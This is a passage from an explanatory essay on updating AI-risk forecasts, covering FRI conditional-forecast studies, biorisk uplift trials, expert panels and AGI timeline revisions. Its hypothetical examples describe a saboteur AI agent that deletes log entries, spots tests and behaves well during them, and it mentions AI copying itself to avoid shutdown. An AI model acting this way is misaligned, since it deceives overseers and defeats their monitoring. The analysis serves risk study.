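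He also warns against defending an old number just to be consistent. By the 1-in-x rule, in 2021 he should have given at most a 50% chance that his estimate would ever double, and it doubled soon afterwards. The new evidence may have been surprisingly strong, but he thinks the first number may simply have been wrong, in which case it is best to say "oops" and correct it.

### Evidence that is hard to weigh

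Bayes' rule is easy to apply when one clean result arrives with known likelihoods. News about AI rarely comes in that form, and small mistakes in the likelihood ratios can matter more than the arithmetic. Invented numbers for the log trial can show how large the errors get.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Three independent warning signs with a likelihood ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125, which raises an estimate from 1% to 56%. If all three come from one software fault, they are worth little more than one sign, and the estimate should stay near 4.8%. The ratio for the second sign should therefore take the first into account. Suppose the first sign is a deletion and the second is a changed timestamp. If a saboteur who has made the deletion has a 90% chance of also changing the timestamp, and a harmless agent who has made it has a 60% chance, the second ratio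 is only 1.5, and the two signs together raise the estimate to 7%. Forecasters make the same mistake when they raise an estimate after an incident and raise it again because experts are worried about that incident.

Selective publication changes how far a result should move an estimate. Suppose the company runs five independent trials and publishes one intact log if it gets any. A harmless agent would almost certainly supply one, but a saboteur would also supply one 97% of the time. Readers who treat the published log as the only trial will lower their estimate to 0.56%, when it should fall only to 0.97%. If a critic runs five trials and publishes only a deletion, the same mistake will raise readers' estimate to 4.8%, when it should rise only to 2.3%. Forecasters therefore need to ask how likely they were to hear about the result under each hypothesis, which depends on who decided what to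 publish.

Reassuring results are weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. If a saboteur notices half of all trials and behaves well in those, its chance of deleting entries falls from 50% to 25%, and an intact log lowers the estimate only to 0.83%. If it notices 80% of them, it deletes entries in 10% of trials, as often as a harmless agent does, and the trial provides no evidence. Above 80%, an intact log raises the estimate very slightly and a deletion lowers it slightly. Anyone who finds a clean result suspicious must therefore find a deletion reassuring, odd as that is. Treating a clean result as proof of concealment and a deletion as proof of sabotage would repeat the reasoning of Spee's witch-hunters. Carlsmith recalls someone worried about AI saying that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, which is the same mistake.

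The hardest evidence to weigh is an event that nobody thought of beforehand. Suppose the agent starts leaving coded notes for other agents. Afterwards, people may feel that this is just what a saboteur would do, and judge the notes 50% likely from a saboteur and 1% likely from a harmless agent. Those figures would raise the probability that the agent is a saboteur from 1% to 34%. But before the event, few people would have predicted coded notes even from a saboteur. If the figures without hindsight were 2% and 1%, the probability should only about double. A partial safeguard is to describe the event to people who haven't heard about it, mixed in with several invented events of the same kind, and ask how likely each would be under both hypotheses.

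## Stating in advance how test results will change the estimate

Hindsight distorts forecasters' judgment less if they write down beforehand how much each possible result would change their estimates. They usually do this with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another occurs. For example, a forecaster might put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if an AI model first passes a certain test. If a model then passes and she still says 0.3%, she should explain why she didn't raise her estimate.

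A conditional forecast reflects both what the event would cause and what it would reveal. In one study, superforecasters gave AI a smaller chance of wiping out humanity by 2100 if no AI system was both highly capable and demonstrably safe in 2070. The researchers suspected that the superforecasters took the absence of safe advanced AI as a sign that there would be no advanced AI at all.

### Choosing questions by how much the answer would matter

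*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a method for finding events worth forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute held one-hour interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI or existential risk. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, gave a new probability assuming it had happened, and usually repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens, with an estimate of the final risk at the end of each branch.

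Question writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers shortlisted 13 for about 20 minutes of study each.

The researchers ranked the questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects her logarithmic score to improve once she learns the answer. If p is her current probability of the catastrophe, q the chance that the answer is yes, and p₁ and p₀ her probabilities after a yes and a no, the value is

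q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p)

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D is the extra penalty she should expect for saying b when the right probability is a. Someone who starts near zero has little uncertainty to remove, so the researchers divide the value by its maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Here are three invented questions for a forecaster who puts the risk at 1%.

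| Question | Chance of yes | Risk after yes | Risk after no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely event, small change | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Unlikely event, moderate change | 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9.3% |
| Remote event, huge change | 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 2.9% |

An improbable event would change a forecaster's estimate most if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, and learning that it didn't would change the estimate very little. Interviewees still tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, and the question writers sometimes removed conditions to make these events more likely.

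Among the questions resolving by 2030, the same one had the highest average value for both superforecasters and experts. The question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or the internet, or stop them moving freely. The superforecasters' average was 3.6% of the maximum value. Nearly all of that came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Under the formula, those forecasts are worth 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%, so the question's top ranking in their group depended on one person's forecasts.

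McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate popular AI questions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold. For 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The comparison favored the new method, because some of the interview questions had been shortlisted for scoring well with the same eight people, while the popular ones had been chosen only for their popularity. Still, one popular question, about whether an AI would win at chess, was almost useless for forecasting extinction.

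To see how several warnings would add up, seven of the superforecasters considered four high-ranking questions together, giving probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers. If all four events happened, their risk estimate would rise about elevenfold, and if none did, it would fall by about 70%. Their average starting estimate had risen from about 0.25% to 0.94% since the earlier survey, because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates. The researchers couldn't tell whether news from the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios had caused the increase.

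### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

None of those questions will resolve for years, but a study of biological risk offers a faster test because one of its conditions came true within months. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and then how that chance would change under 13 scenarios for what AI could do.

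The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in the first quarter of 2026. The generalists gave similar answers. The test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and on working out why experiments fail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent AI model, points out that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material and measure relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Experts scored only 21.1% on the questions that can be answered without images.

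Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

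The experts also forecast the effect of safeguards. Their median forecast of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these forecasts, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Part of that drop may reflect other precautions the experts had in mind, since governments that pass such laws are probably careful in other ways too.

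Oddly, the experts gave a higher risk if AI did well on a test of knowledge (1.5%) than if half of all non-experts could make a live virus (1.25%). The difference is small, and the experts may have read the two scenarios differently, but it suggests that they expected an AI with a high score to give a lot of practical help.

### Whether AI helped novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) soon measured the practical help from AI models directly, in a randomised trial. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers gave 76 of them the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The models included o3, which had passed the virology test.

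For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. Five people (6.6%) in the group with only the internet completed all three tasks, compared with four (5.2%) in the group that also had the models.

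The models looked more helpful on measures of partial progress. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, designed after the results were in, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

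So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Consider someone who thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely. A doubling would produce a non-significant result 64% of the time and no effect would produce one about 95% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the result should lower her probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. For a tripling, the same sum gives 22%. (The actual counts slightly favoured the group without models, which is somewhat stronger evidence than a bare "not significant".)

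### What the forecasters expected, and how they reacted

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, before the results came in, to predict how many people would complete the three core tasks. The table shows median forecasts, and the last column is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

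| Group | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters predicted both success rates most accurately, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. The results were similar on 12 questions about the trial, where the 15 most accurate people included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

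The virologists did better on the ratio, which matters more for judging what AI adds. They badly overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory, but they expected models to raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters expected models to double it. The virologists' ratio is closer to both the observed 0.8 and the pooled estimate of 1.4. The comparison is rough because a ratio of two medians may not match what a typical member of the group believed.

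The forecasters had also estimated the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, six lowered their estimate, eight kept it the same and one raised it, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

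These changes are modest, which is appropriate for such weak evidence. Forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to build a virus by more than their estimates of an outbreak, which makes sense because an outbreak also depends on motives, materials and luck, which the trial didn't measure. But the trial can't account for the whole change, because forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts and three more months of news before revising their estimates. Their estimates also moved closer together, but seeing each other's forecasts could have caused that by itself.

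Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change the forecasts. If 5% of people with models succeeded, the median risk of an outbreak was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded while the internet group stayed at 5%, it was 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. A tenfold increase in novices' success raised the forecast risk about fourfold.

The forecasters didn't expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the group with models was a 7% success rate if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat of the same size could hardly distinguish these rates, since a true rate of 7% among 77 people could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 1% to 13%. Anyone who wants to use the trial as an indicator will need more participants, or easier tasks that more people finish.

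### Why the test and the trial point in different directions

AI did better on the virology test than almost anyone had forecast, but it helped beginners in the laboratory trial less than similar forecasters had expected. These results are compatible because the test measures how well a model answers questions that experts wrote, while the trial measures what beginners achieve with access to a model.

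Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often don't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA and chemicals, the AI models often gave wrong answers. Participants with access to the models placed their first orders sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right things. Some of the skill is physical, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may also have used the models badly, since two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image, but those who used the models more did no better at the cell task.

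The trial is much better evidence of what a beginner could do in 2025. It is weaker evidence about people with some training, because it included none of them, and they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. It may also understate the danger from later models, which are better at biology and which more people know how to use. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than it would be for someone working in secret.

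The two surveys of forecasters gave similar estimates of the risk if people showed real laboratory skill. Both started from a baseline of 0.3%. In the first, the median expert gave a risk of 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus, and in the second, the median forecaster gave 1.3% if half of novices completed the core tasks. The inference from a high test score to a risk of 1.5% is more doubtful.

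Forecasters don't seem to have followed that link. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after o3 had passed the virology test, so a panel that applied the earlier rule should have started near 1.5%. It started at 0.3%, even though it defined an outbreak more broadly in at least one respect, by including financial damage. The two panels weren't the same people, and some members of the second may not have known about o3. Departing from the rule can also be reasonable. An expert who expects AI to pass a test after 2030, and sees it pass in 2025, can conclude either that AI is more dangerous than she thought or that the test was easier. Her conditional forecast should have allowed for the second possibility, and if it didn't, 1.5% was too high.

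### Checking that the numbers fit together

An overall forecast and a conditional one limit each other. By the 1-in-x rule from Carlsmith's essay, a capability that would raise the risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, can have at most a 20% chance. The risk without the capability then follows from

P(U) = P(c) × P(U given c) + P(not c) × P(U given not c)

where U is the epidemic and c the capability. At exactly 20%, the risk without the capability would be zero, which nobody believes, since people could cause epidemics before AI. If the capability has a 10% chance, the risk without it is

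(0.3% − 10% × 1.5%) / 90% = 0.17%

Someone who thinks the risk without the capability is at least 0.2% can put the chance of the capability at no more than about 8%. That is consistent with the views of experts who expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030. An expert who thought AI had a 50% chance of passing by early 2026 would have had to raise her overall risk estimate to at least 0.75%, or lower her estimate of the risk with the capability.

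The check requires one person to give all the answers at one time, about the same outcome and period. It also needs the exact condition, which here is a result in the first quarter of 2026, not at any time before 2040. Once the result is known, the old overall estimate is out of date and can no longer be checked.

Group medians can fail the check even when every member passes it. Take three invented forecasters.

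| | Chance of capability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% |
| Ben | 50% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Cara | 50% | 2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% |

The first three rows are consistent. In the last row, a 50% chance of a 1.5% risk already gives 0.75%, more than double the overall figure. The medians come from different people, and nobody in the group holds that combination of views. So we can't conclude from a published 0.3% and 1.5% that the group gave the capability less than a 20% chance, or from a failed check on medians that anyone reasoned badly.

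McCaslin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by checking each person's answers during the survey and asking them to revise answers that conflicted. An analyst who needs group figures that satisfy the rule can average each person's probability that both events happen, then divide that average by the group's average probability of the capability. For Ann, Ben and Cara, this gives a conditional risk of 1.1% and an overall risk of 0.53%.

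### Looking for a question that would settle the argument

Conditional forecasts can also show what each side of a dispute would accept as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2023 debate between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, participants read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change each side's estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

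One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if nobody had found such abilities by 2030. The sceptics also looked for evidence about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways, while the worried group looked for progress in making AI safe. AI's near-term effect on the economy, though often debated in public, wasn't a strong crux for either side.

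The median sceptic initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, and many people who changed their estimates didn't credit the debate. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Resolving one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

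The consistency check partly explains this. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and gives a crux a 20% chance of resolving yes, a yes can raise her estimate to at most 0.5%. Her estimate could go higher only after an event she considers very unlikely. Almost any convergence that participants could expect by 2030 therefore had to come from the worried group lowering its estimates, but its members had reasons for concern that a few quiet years wouldn't remove. They expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds.

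### The pilot on faster AI research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller survey in 2025 on whether AI could speed up its own development. Eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters, estimated the chance that progress would triple in speed, meaning that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", the computing power that developers would need to reach the same ability with older algorithms.

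The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. On the condition that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose. AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have given either group little new information, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. The month-long projects are therefore the better indicator, although these medians come from 18 people, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude on other questions.

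The superforecasters and experts agreed about speed but not about harm. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when they assumed that progress had tripled in speed, so the gap stayed the same in relative terms but grew in percentage points. If both doubled, for example, 0.5% and 18% would become 1% and 36%. The written reasons suggest that the groups disagreed about what a tripling would mean. The experts mostly thought it meant that AI had reached human level in general and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether AI would have reached that level, and they doubted that it would transform energy use because they expected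 physical limits and human intervention to get in the way.

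## Asking the same forecasters again over time

To find out whether experts are becoming more worried about AI, researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once and record the date of every answer. Otherwise the numbers can change even if nobody has changed their mind.

Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 8% and 10%, for a median of 2%. If the two least worried experts skip the next survey, the median rises to 8% even if the other three give the same answers as before. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a change of opinion by comparing only people who answered both times, although those who stay may differ from those who drop out.

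When a question has a fixed deadline, forecasts can fall simply because less time remains. A forecaster who always thinks a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year will say, at the end of 2025, that it has a 9.6% chance of happening by the end of 2030. At the end of 2028 she will say 4%. If researchers ask about "the next five years" instead, her answer stays at 9.6%, but each survey then covers a different period and resolves on a different date.

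### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its panel in June 2025 to collect forecasts repeatedly and score them. It surveys members roughly once a month and plans to continue into 2028. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 policy researchers and the 60 superforecasters. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 1,400 members of the public also take part, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

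Each survey, or wave, has a theme, such as robotics or security. When the answer is a quantity or a date, members give a best guess and a range, and they explain their reasoning in writing. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations and found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. For example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. When people disagree this much, a change in who answers can easily move the average.

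Response rates vary between professions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) received responses from 277 experts, including 60 economists and 57 people from industry. That is 88% of the panel's economists but only 75% of its industry members. This imbalance probably had little effect on the results, because the professions gave much the same forecasts in the first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce. If the pessimists in every profession stopped responding, that would be harder to notice.

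### The first repeat measurement

In the first wave, in summer 2025, members forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by impact. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Each member assigned probabilities to the levels, which gives an expected level for that member.

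The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters, about two-thirds of the panel, answered both times. The table shows the average level they expected.

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
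| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert who moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level would show a change of 0.20. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which halved the gap between them and the experts. In 2025 they most often rated "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level, and by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century".

The institute found that 74% of the 264 people stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% (about 40 people) raised it and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than a point. If changes this large were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five. The averages are better evidence of a rise because they also count the many small changes, but the rise is modest.

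Some of the large moves may be noise. People asked to place AI on a scale between credit cards and the rise of humans might give a different answer a week later without having learned anything. The institute could measure this by asking some members the same question twice within two weeks. The scale also measures impact, whether good or bad, so someone who now expects AI to cure more diseases would move up it, as would someone who now expects a disaster.

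### Forecasting METR's time horizon

Another question in the same survey resolves at the end of 2026. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

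On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months to go. Later models can only raise the figure, because the question is about the longest horizon achieved.

The forecasts look low when converted into a growth rate. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December means doubling about every 216 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. The median expert's forecast therefore implied a return to the slower historical rate. At the 2025 rate, the 80% horizon would reach about 5.6 hours by the end of 2026, assuming it grows as fast as the measure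 Greenblatt used.

The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. This is odd because it would mean that the doubling time lengthened to roughly three years after 2026. Possibly no individual expert expected such a slowdown, since the two medians can come from different people and forecasters who allow for long delays push the median date later. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is more consistent with their forecast for 2026.

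### Catastrophe forecasts with one measurement

In May and June 2026, panel members forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. They answered once for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and once for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' median forecasts.

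| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Assuming such a disaster happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. For an expert at 62%, that means about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The smaller disaster is more useful for tracking than the larger catastrophe because these dates are earlier, so the panel should get some feedback within a few years.

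These figures don't show a trend yet, because the institute has published only one set of answers to these questions. Older surveys can't serve as earlier data points. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, but they were a different group and their figure wasn't tied to a speed of AI progress, so the difference between it and the 10% in the table isn't evidence that forecasts have risen. The panel's next wave, in June and July 2026, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives forecasts for the same kinds of scenario, including 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, against 1.65 million if it is slow.

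Even when the institute repeats the catastrophe questions, the answers may not show an increase in risk. Suppose that in 2028 everyone still gives a 2% chance of catastrophe under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, but rapid progress now looks almost certain. Both lines on the chart would be flat, although the members would think catastrophe was much more likely than before. To see the change, analysts also need to track the probability members give to each scenario.

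### Predicted votes reported as probabilities

For the forecasts published in November 2025, the panel's experts estimated what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. That is a different question from how likely each scenario is, but the institute's launch report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

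A predicted share of the vote isn't a probability. One forecaster might be certain that 23% of members will choose "rapid", while another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect "rapid" to get 23% of the vote on average, but only the second thinks most members might choose it. Readers pointed out the mistake within days, and the institute corrected its wording before the end of the month. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario.

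If the error had not been corrected, an analyst might have used 23% and 28% to weight the catastrophe forecasts of 10% and 2%, and assumed a risk between those two for the moderate scenario. This would give an overall risk of 3.8% to 7.8% by 2100, using weights that nobody had offered as probabilities. Or the institute might have asked for the probability directly in a later wave and received an answer of 35%, which would have looked like a rise of 12 percentage points.

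The institute avoided this problem in 2026 when it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065.

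These answers are still easy to misreport. The institute's own heading gives a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but that date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave exactly the median answers would see an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. That makes the overall chance by 2050 only 40%, and it would reach 50% in the late 2050s. If a later survey asked for the date without that assumption, the answer could be seven or eight years later even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

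Events can also tempt researchers to alter a question. In June 2026 the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count because both models had already been released. If the institute widened the question to cover such orders, forecasts would rise because the question had become easier to satisfy. It would be better to keep the old question and add the wider one.

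### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Readers can learn more about why a forecast changed from an individual forecaster than from a panel median. The best documented examples are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*. That detailed scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two forecasters' median dates for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

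| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

According to Greenblatt, progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate on METR's measure. But he had thought an even larger jump was possible, to eight-hour tasks at 50% success by August, and it hadn't happened. Kokotajlo broadly agreed and moved his median to the end of 2029 in August. People who expect extremely fast progress should move their dates later when progress is only fast. Lifland changed his forecast partly because he and his colleagues had corrected errors in their model, and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

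In the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI good enough that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast trend on METR's tasks, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

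In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All the methods gave similar answers, and the dates moved slightly earlier. The agreement somewhat reassured Kokotajlo. However, the same people chose the inputs for every method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

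The largest change in the forecasts came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

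Plotting all these forecasts as one line would mix different things. The headline milestone changed from AGI to the Automated Coder and then to the superhuman AI researcher. In August the group also decided to forecast on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, it was unclear whether the dates allowed for governments slowing AI development. The oldest points are partly reconstructions. For example, Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 is inferred from a forecast of a 30% chance by 2040.

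Several newspapers also made the delay look larger than it was. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, they compared its median-based results with 2027, which had been the most likely single year, not the median. A forecaster who thinks AGI could take decades will have a median later than her most likely year.

The group's comparison of its scenario with reality has the same difficulty. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%. Part of the rise reflects new data, but the group had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation.

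### Were the reversals an overreaction?

During 2025 the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved towards later dates, and in early 2026 many well-known forecasters moved towards earlier ones. Most of these people follow the same METR results and read each other's forecasts, and Kokotajlo says he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that the changes were right.

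The reversals also don't prove that forecasters overreacted. If someone's probability of AGI by a fixed date went from 50% to 30%, then 45%, then 65%, the total movement would be 0.10, well below the 0.25 expected under the movement test. The reasons forecasters give for changing their dates are more informative than the pattern of the dates.

The reasons for the April 2026 change are mostly good. Models had improved faster than the two men expected, on a measure they had chosen beforehand. Kokotajlo's cut in the required horizon from three years to one is the weak point, because it came from his impression of a single model. At a doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total change.

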